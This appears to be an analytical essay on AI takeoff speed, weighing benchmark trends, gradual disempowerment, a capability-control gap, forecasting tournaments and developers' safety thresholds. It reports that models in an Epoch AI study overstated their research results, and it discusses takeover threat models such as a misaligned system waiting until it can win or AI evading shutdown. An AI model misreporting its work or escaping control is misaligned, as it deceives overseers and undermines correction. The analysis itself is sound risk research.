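Whether these results show acceleration depends on the measure. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration.

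Diminishing returns can produce this difference. Imagine an expert who scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 0.9 after 40 hours took twice as long as the expert to reach that score, so it counts as half as efficient. A model that scores 1.0 after 40 hours counts as equally efficient, so an 11 percent better result doubles the measured efficiency. Efficiency is the right measure for a company that has more ideas than it has computing power to test. The final score matters more for judging whether AI will make better discoveries than people.

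TasteVal supplies the research problem and a quick way to check progress. AI has done worse on tests without that help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers. The original researchers graded the papers and rejected both. A second model failed in similar ways. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain the results away. However, two questions are a very small sample, and graders may be hard on a paper that approaches their own problem differently.

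*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which matters if companies plan to let AI judge its own research. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one. In autonomous research runs by Prime Intellect, an AI company, some models chose and interpreted experiments much better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

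METR's November update included tasks of this kind too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. But Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real work its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts this gap at 33-fold for extrapolations of METR's chart at 80 percent reliability.

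These results are more consistent than they first appear. AI can now search efficiently for improvements once someone has defined the problem and how to measure success, and much of AI research consists of such searches. AI could therefore speed up a company's work considerably while people still supplied most of the new ideas.

### Readings that would separate the views

The record so far fits the fast continuous view best. Progress has sped up, and each model has been a moderate step beyond the last. In dprkay's version of METR's chart, what appear to be successive versions of the same model are about three weeks of progress apart.

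These measurements don't refute the gradual view, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about AI's effects outside the laboratory, which no benchmark measures. But they also wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. If AI really accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, that judgement has held up poorly. The best evidence for their position is AI's failures in open-ended research.

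None of the measurements shows a jump of the kind Yudkowsky expects, though this is only weak evidence against one if the threshold is still ahead. The acceleration could come from the early stages of a self-sustaining loop or from a one-time gain due to good coding tools.

AECI could help distinguish these possibilities within a year. By dprkay's reading, it has recently been rising about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If Mythos was a single step and coding tools have already given most of their benefit, AECI should rise about 15 points in the next year. A step followed by the steeper slope would give about 25, and a lasting doubling of the pace would give 29. A gain of 45 or 60 would mean that the acceleration was compounding. A gain that large would be strong evidence only if METR could repeat the analysis with other companies' internal models included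 and with benchmarks that the models had not nearly saturated.

Research tasks without an answer key would be even more informative. If scores on them rose a year or so after coding scores did, the remaining human share of AI research would be shrinking, and the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger. If research scores stayed low while time horizons went from days to months, benchmark progress would be a poor guide to research. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so repeated trials like Kirgis and colleagues' would need far more than two questions.

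To detect a jump, a company would have to test its models frequently during training, using tests on which they could still score much higher, and compare each gain with the computing power and research used to produce it. If a model made a year's worth of progress between two tests a week apart, that would be a discontinuity in time. If research effort had not risen to match, it would also break the approximate continuity that Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes. Public benchmarks would show the jump only after the company released the model.

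## Whether gradual development is safer

If AI develops gradually, people should see a weak version of each danger before they face a strong one, which is a reason to expect gradual development to be fairly safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could still end with humanity permanently losing control of its future. In the paper's scenario, AI improves step by step, no AI system plots against anyone, and each one may do roughly what its users ask.

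### Losing control without a takeover

Economies, cultures and governments serve people, however imperfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

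In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and workers have earned about 60 percent of output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, leaving people free to do more complex work. If AI becomes better and cheaper at almost all mental work, companies that insist on human staff or close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. People who expect this will invest less in their own skills and fall behind sooner. Rising wages would be little reassurance, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Once people earn little, companies have less reason to make what people want.

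This could begin while AI still works alongside people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams will win the business if they are cheaper, even if their work reflects human values less faithfully.

Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them used to die out with those communities, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such ideas circulating without human believers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but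 it spread partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law, and they have needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used AI for administration and policing would depend on its citizens even less. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

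A healthy government might try to repair a failing economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, and the companies could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

People might barely notice losing power while they were getting richer. Suppose their income grows by 3 percent a year and the whole economy by 30 percent, with the difference going to activities that AI systems run for their own purposes. After 20 years, people are 1.8 times as rich as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to just under 1 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford to live.

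Gradual disempowerment has no defining event, so nobody knows when to raise the alarm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, but they don't know which levels would be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in armed forces, where people could give up authority through changes too small to detect in time. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

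### Who would still be in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that people could lose their wages and still own the companies, computers and AI systems that produce everything. Income would then go to the owners, who could have AI invest it for them. He accepts that this could severely concentrate wealth and power, but not that everyone would lose control. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. If they had honest AI advisers, he sees little reason why they would compete until they all lost power. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

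One answer is that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of a king who cannot decide how to spend it. But British kings lost that power through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing it, so the example partly supports Davidson.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms selling products based on their models. People who use slightly misaligned AI get ahead of people who don't. They come to believe that using it is harmless, and choose AI products that don't warn them otherwise. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned, and Davidson doubts that it would, because people would have millions of AI systems working on alignment.

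His objection is persuasive against the claim that all humans would lose power. But everyone outside the few dozen could still lose their influence, even without a jump in AI.

### A widening gap between smooth curves

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the more general problem in a formula. Let C_AI(t) stand for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. The capability-control gap is

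G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

and its rate of change is

dG/dt = dC_AI/dt − dC_control/dt

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if both grow at a constant rate. Suppose AI's capabilities require 100 units of control today and 10 more each year, while society has 120 units and gains six a year. The gap starts at −20, grows by four a year and reaches zero after five years, after which control is inadequate.

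The Sienickis treat the formula as a way of organising questions, not as a measurement, because nobody has a common scale for capability and control. They note that control can remain sufficient while the gap widens, as it does for five years in the example, and that a gap that never changes can be dangerous throughout. The size of the gap also does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

Whether the gap between capability and control is widening can depend on the choice of scale. If capability rises from 100 to 200 while control rises from 50 to 110, the difference grows from 50 to 90, but capability falls from 2 times control to about 1.8 times. A single total can also hide a serious weakness, since better email filters could raise the total without making a laboratory more secure. The Sienickis therefore recommend assessing each type of failure separately.

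They also warn that slow responses don't necessarily mean the gap is widening. A company might change its AI systems every three months and need a year to develop new safeguards. It would still be safe if its existing restrictions covered the changes, or if it held them back until the new safeguards were ready.

The mathematics, which is little more than subtraction, shows that smooth progress doesn't imply low risk, because progress can be smooth and still outpace control. It doesn't show that control is actually falling behind. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that acceleration is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. They also propose a useful test for gradual disempowerment, which is whether people still have a realistic way to take back the decisions they have handed over. If they do, handing over even a great many decisions isn't permanent disempowerment.

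### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would hand over so much so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that the forecasts in gradual scenarios are "rather unlikely" because they treat society as a passive audience for technology. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that holds it back.

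People have often organised against technologies that threatened them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America fought for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. Close relationships with AI could also divide people, since some would grow attached to their AI companions while others would resent being managed by a machine.

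He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger employment protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies, so he finds a single worldwide slide into powerlessness implausible. People's beliefs about AI also matter, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. A widespread belief that superintelligence is near could make governments restrict AI or race to build it. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in society that could come before a technological one and might even prevent it.

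There is already some evidence of such reactions. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Less than a week later, his post had 170 million views, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). But Coxon was warning about self-improving superintelligence, a more dramatic danger than a slow loss of influence. The following month, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced readers to gradual disempowerment. Its title suggests that the slower danger had caused little public alarm.

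Defenders of the scenario can also point out that earlier protesters had leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed when soldiers change sides. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of this leverage, so the success of past movements is weak evidence about a society that no longer needs human labour. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

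Differences between countries may not help either. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries limit AI and others don't, the most powerful economies will be the ones whose people have the least influence. They describe a danger that people can still avert, and they don't predict that nobody will try.

Jedlička is most convincing about the early stages, when people still have leverage and reasons to be angry. His argument makes it seem less likely that the whole process would be smooth and uniform, but he gives no probabilities, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. A revolt might not make anyone safer, because if it failed, the government could respond by replacing unreliable human officials and soldiers with AI.

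### Is an intelligence explosion the wrong question?

Smith observed in November 2026 that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about recursive self-improvement. People argued over whether it was near and whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause AI progress to prevent an intelligence explosion. He was increasingly sceptical that this was the right discussion to have.

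Evidence against an intelligence explosion would not show that AI is safe, because gradual disempowerment is also a danger. Even if economists showed that AI research has steeply diminishing returns, companies could still replace most of their workers with AI over 30 years. A pause in developing new models would not stop anyone from using existing ones to do this, or to break into a hospital's computers. A government that waited for signs of an explosion might act too late to deal with either problem.

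The speed of AI development still matters because it largely determines whether people can notice a mistake and correct it before it becomes permanent. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* argues that a continuous change is equivalent to a jump once it happens faster than people can observe it, decide what to do and act. Davidson uses the same consideration to set priorities. He argues that it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup by the time it becomes obvious. He would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand it much better once it has begun and could use AI to help them respond.

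Fast progress can also overwhelm people with decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a century of technological progress in a few years would force people to make many choices that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons and the moral status of digital minds. Suppose a century normally brings 20 such choices, one every five years, and governments take two years to settle each. If the same progress takes only ten years, a new choice arises every six months, and governments have to deal with four at a time.

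The extra time that gradual development gives people to correct mistakes is a strong reason to value slower progress, but a weaker reason to postpone work on gradual disempowerment. Extra time helps only if people recognise a mistake and still have the power to correct it. People understood the harm from fossil fuels only after economies depended on them. With gradual disempowerment, each year of delay could also leave people with less influence over the companies and governments that would have to change.

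Gradual disempowerment could also happen faster than its name implies. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" may mean only a few years. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely in the 2030s. That is one person's guess, but it shows that people who worry about gradual loss of control do not necessarily expect it to take generations.

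Gradual development is still probably safer than a jump to the same capabilities. A jump would not remove the pressure to replace people with AI, and it would add the danger of a powerful system that nobody had learned to control. The main counterargument is that a sudden shock might alarm people into acting, whereas a slow decline might not.

### What each risk depends on

| Risk | What it depends on | Reason |
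| --- | --- | --- |
| The first dangerous AI system appears with no weaker version to learn from | A jump | Continuous progress would produce systems in between |
| One project gains a decisive lead | A jump, or extremely fast growth | Otherwise rivals are only slightly behind |
| New AI systems make safeguards obsolete before replacements are ready | Speed | Developers and governments need time to test and respond |
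| People face too many irreversible decisions at once | Speed | Each decision takes time to settle |
| Criminals misuse AI | Neither | Existing models are already useful to them |
| Most people lose influence as AI replaces their labour | Neither | Competition can cause this at any pace |
| A misaligned system waits until it can win | Neither | A small gain in ability can tip its decision |

"Neither" means that the risk can arise without a jump or unusually fast progress, but pace could still affect how bad the harm would be. For example, hospitals could defend themselves better against criminals if new attack methods arrived more slowly.

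The risk from misalignment depends only partly on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so evidence against a jump should lower the estimated risk from misalignment, but by less than it lowers the estimated risk of a decisive lead.

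## How the assumed curve changes a risk estimate

The more someone's estimate of the danger depends on a jump, the more doubts about the jump should lower it. A simple model can illustrate the calculation. Its probabilities and the time needed for safeguards are hypothetical, and only the two doubling times come from measurements (METR's older and newer estimates for time horizons).

### Two doublings of warning

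Suppose a warning sign appears when AI can do tasks that take people a week, and a dangerous capability appears when it can do tasks that take them four weeks. Suppose also that developers and governments need 12 months after the sign to put safeguards in place. Task length doubles twice between the sign and the danger, so the warning time is twice the doubling time.

| Curve | Doubling time | Warning time | Compared with the 12 months needed |
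| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | 7 months | 14 months | 2 months to spare |
| Fast continuous | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 4.8 months too short |
| Jump | none | none | 12 months too short |

The seven-month curve stands in for the gradual view here, although that view also allows for faster progress in the laboratory.

When people recognise the danger at a quarter of its full level, safeguards are ready in time only if each doubling takes at least six months. On the fast curve, people would have to recognise it at a tenth of its full level, about 3.3 doublings ahead. Plans based on the current pace can also fail if growth accelerates. If the first doubling takes seven months and the second only 3.6, the warning lasts 10.6 months, and safeguards that seemed certain to be ready arrive six weeks late.

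### Weighting the curves

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent if development is gradual, 5 percent if it is fast but continuous, and 20 percent if there is a jump. The overall risk is the average of these three figures, weighted by the probability of each curve. Anna thinks gradual development is most likely, while Ben gives a jump a higher probability than she does.

| | Gradual | Fast continuous | Jump | Total |
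| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe on this curve | 1% | 5% | 20% | |
| Anna's probability for the curve | 60% | 35% | 5% | 100% |
| Contribution to Anna's risk | 0.60 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 3.35% |
| Ben's probability for the curve | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Contribution to Ben's risk | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.00 | 8.70% |

Anna gives a jump a 5 percent chance, but it accounts for about 30 percent of her total risk (1.00/3.35), compared with about 69 percent of Ben's. Ben's total is 2.6 times Anna's, even though they agree on how dangerous each curve is.

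Anna and Ben should also value the same precautions differently. If people could build safeguards in six months instead of 12, the 7.2 months of warning on the fast curve would be enough. Suppose the faster work cut the risk on that curve from 5 to 1 percent. Anna's total risk would fall by 42 percent and Ben's by only 23 percent. Protections that need no warning and halve the risk from a jump would cut Anna's total by 15 percent and Ben's by 34 percent.

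The 20 percent figure is the hardest to defend, because nobody has seen a jump of this kind. If Anna tries 5 percent and 60 percent instead, her total ranges from 2.6 to 5.35 percent. She would do better to report that range than a single number with two decimal places.

### A pilot study of acceleration

Few surveys ask people separately how fast AI will develop and how much harm would follow. METR (2025) did so in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on general forecasting questions.

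METR asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The median expert gave this speedup a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

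METR then asked participants to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. Success at day-long research tasks would have given either group little new information, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

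That condition may soon be testable. If the recent pace continues, public models' time horizons on tasks with checkable answers will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in about ten months. But open-ended projects are harder, so AI may take longer to meet the study's condition.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

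By a rough calculation, the difference over speed could explain little of this gap. Suppose a superforecaster gives acceleration an 8 percent chance and an extreme event a 0.5 percent chance. Even if the event could happen only after an acceleration, its chance in that case would be 0.5/8, or about 6 percent. If the superforecaster adopted the experts' 20 percent for acceleration and changed nothing else, the chance of the event would rise to 1.25 percent, still far below 18 percent. The calculation treats group medians as one person's beliefs, but even a large error would not change the conclusion.

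Participants' written reasons are consistent with this. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AI with human-level general abilities, which would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on that assumption and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

METR describes the results as only suggestive. Answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians considerably. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants may have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

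### Twenty percent against 0.12 percent

In an earlier and much longer exercise, held in April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The researchers asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

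The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

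The final medians differ by a factor of about 167. Anna's and Ben's estimates can differ by at most a factor of 20, because any weighting of their three curves gives a total between 1 and 20 percent. Beliefs about the curve alone could explain a 167-fold gap only if both groups thought the most dangerous curve was at least 167 times as dangerous as the safest. Otherwise, the groups must also disagree about how dangerous a given curve is.

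Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For one typical pair of participants, a yes would widen their disagreement from about 23 percentage points to 30, while a no would narrow it to 19. The pair's combined forecast put the chance of a yes at about 22 percent. On average, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent, mostly because concerned people would become slightly less worried if the answer were no.

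Questions about speed did worse. One was whether the computing power needed to match the best result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month, which is about four years of progress at a threefold improvement per year. Its answer would close only 1.4 percent of the gap for the typical pair. Another was whether an AI system would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, and its answer would close 1.6 percent.

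Beliefs about speed could account for more of the disagreement than these figures of 1 or 2 percent suggest, because the method multiplies the effect of each answer by its probability. An event that would change many minds therefore adds little to the figure if people think it unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the participants would probably disagree less already. The result does show that the concerned group was not relying on an early jump, since its median would have fallen only from 25 to about 23 percent if the sudden gain in efficiency had not appeared by 2030.

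Faster progress doesn't always make people more worried. When asked about economic growth, the median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 percent. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one and four saw no difference. Some thought AI useful enough to produce such growth must be fairly controllable, while others thought it must be dangerously powerful. Learning whether such growth will happen would be expected to push the groups further apart.

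Timing matters much more over long periods. Sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group an 88 percent chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, and thought robots would take longer than software.

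Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group put the probability of such a disaster before 2100 at 35 percent, and the sceptics put it at 7.6 percent, a ratio of about 4.6. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent, a ratio of 1.3. Much of the disagreement about these harms is therefore about when they would happen. But three of the 11 sceptics expected AI never to displace humans in this way, so some of the disagreement would remain however long people waited.

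The study does not estimate what share of the gap beliefs about speed explain, and any figure would depend on what else was held fixed. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, and speed affects some of these answers too. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one concerned participant replied that smooth progress might avoid existential risk by default. A misaligned system would then exist alongside many others nearly as capable, which might have reasons to stop it.

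Some of the disagreement was about how the world changes in general. The sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans on new continents, which often led to the extinction of large animals. *Making AI Inevitable* similarly traces prominent disputes about AI's future more to assumptions about history and technological change than to technical facts. These different starting assumptions help explain why two months of discussion changed so little.

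### How the predictions have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four on AI progress.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
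| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about technologies for green hydrogen and for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about all technology.

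Forecasters continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader noted that the benchmark had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

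In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most events that those leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

At the other extreme, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project calculated that measurable progress through the end of 2025 was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised its preliminary estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This range doesn't account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

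Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected and slower than the best-known fast scenario. This gives Anna a reason to shift probability from the gradual curve to the fast continuous one. If she moves 20 percentage points, her total risk rises from 3.35 to 4.15 percent. The record gives her much less reason to raise the 5 percent probability she assigns to a jump, because the trend has stayed fairly smooth even though its pace surprised forecasters.

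The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are not good evidence that their estimates of existential risk are more accurate. Across all the questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Forecasters who were wrong about a benchmark in 2025 have reason to revise their beliefs about the speed of AI development, but the error gives them little information about how dangerous a given speed would be.

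### What follows from doubting the singularity

Thorstad draws a conclusion about risk from his doubts about explosive self-improvement. Harris explains in *Summary* that Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the singularity hypothesis to argue that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who becomes more sceptical of the hypothesis might naturally become more sceptical of the extinction claim. A forum post, also called *Summary*, says that concern should fall only "insofar as" it depends on the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument or similar reasoning.

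With that limit, the inference is sound, and Ben's figures show how much it can lower a risk estimate. Suppose Thorstad persuades him to cut the probability of a jump from 30 to 5 percent. If Ben moves the difference to the gradual curve, his total risk falls from 8.7 to 3.95 percent. If he moves it to the fast continuous curve, his total risk falls to 4.95 percent. Either way he has good reason to be much less worried, but the risk is still about 45 percent of his original estimate in the first case and 57 percent in the second.

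Thorstad's points about diminishing returns and bottlenecks also count against fast continuous progress, so Ben might move even more probability to the gradual curve. If he became certain of gradual development, his total would be 1 percent. To go lower, he would also have to reduce his estimate of the danger on that curve, and doubts about a singularity give him no reason to do so. Risks on that curve, such as criminals' use of existing models and gradual disempowerment, don't depend on a singularity.

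The definition of the hypothesis matters too. In Thorstad's version, AI's intelligence must grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. A reader of the forum post asked why a few days of such growth wouldn't be enough. The reply was that growth that soon stopped would be like the rise in world population from 1800 to 2000, impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader answered that the break would come once humans were no longer the most intelligent agents or no longer controlled their future, however long growth continued afterwards.

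For a risk assessment, the reader's argument is stronger. In the model above, the danger arrives two doublings after the warning sign, so growth has to be fast for only those two doublings, not the ten needed for a thousandfold increase. Even if Thorstad is right that nothing will sustain growth for ten doublings, people could still have only 7.2 months to prepare.

Both groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study accepted Thorstad's principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something more intelligent. People need to agree on what would be ordinary before they can use the principle to settle the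 matter.

### Errors to avoid

The simplest mistake is to assess only the most likely curve. Anna would then report a risk of 1 percent, less than a third of her true total. Ben would report 5 percent instead of 8.7.

Averaging the curves before assessing them is a less obvious mistake. Anna's average warning time is 10.9 months (0.6 × 14 + 0.35 × 7.2), about a month less than safeguards need. No curve in her model gives 10.9 months of warning, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the warning will be at least 4.8 months too short. The average could lead her to conclude, wrongly, that a small improvement would solve the problem. She should work out the consequences on each curve before averaging.

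People can also get the risk wrong by multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent. Three of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said their main disagreement was that a long chain of things would have to go wrong before AI caused extinction. Suppose a catastrophe requires fast progress, late safeguards and a slow government response, and each has a 40 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 6.4 percent. But fast progress is a major reason safeguards would be late. If safeguards are late in 90 percent of cases where progress is fast, and governments are too slow in 80 percent of those, the chance of all three is 28.8 percent (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8).

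The same mistake can make evidence for fast progress look stronger than it is. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the other three results between 2.2 and 3.5 times. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' expectations. But improvements in the same few language models produced all four results, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If the true ratio is 3 to 1, Anna's odds between the fast and gradual curves should go from 35:60 to 105:60. At 65 to 1, she would almost rule out the gradual curve.

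Readers cannot add up the percentages by which Rosenberg and colleagues' questions would narrow the disagreement, because the answers are probably correlated. If AI wrote and released better AI, for example, METR would probably also be more likely to find dangerous abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute did not measure these correlations, so it does not know how people would react to learning several answers at once.

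A single overall risk estimate hides why forecasters disagree. Someone who reports a 4 percent risk may expect slow progress but consider it dangerous, or expect fast progress but trust the safeguards, and different evidence should change that person's mind in each case. Forecasters should therefore give a probability for each curve and a separate risk estimate for that curve. The Forecasting Research Institute has moved in this direction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which many of the questions specify how fast AI progresses. The survey covers the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity, along with several smaller harms.

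## How developers' safety thresholds depend on the assumption

Forecasters can estimate risk separately for gradual and sudden development, but an AI company has to choose one set of rules for its next model. Companies often base these rules on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The company sets a warning level some way below the threshold, tests its models at intervals, and starts adding safeguards when a model reaches the warning level.

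Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its existing safeguards for a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The distance required depends on how much models might improve before the next test, and therefore on whether progress is assumed to be gradual or sudden.

### How wide a margin has to be

Suppose a model scores just below the warning level. The company keeps improving it, finds at the next test that it has passed that level, and then needs time to install the safeguards. The margin between the warning level and the threshold must cover all the progress from the first test until the safeguards are working. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and this period lasts t years, the margin must be at least a factor of g^t in effective compute.

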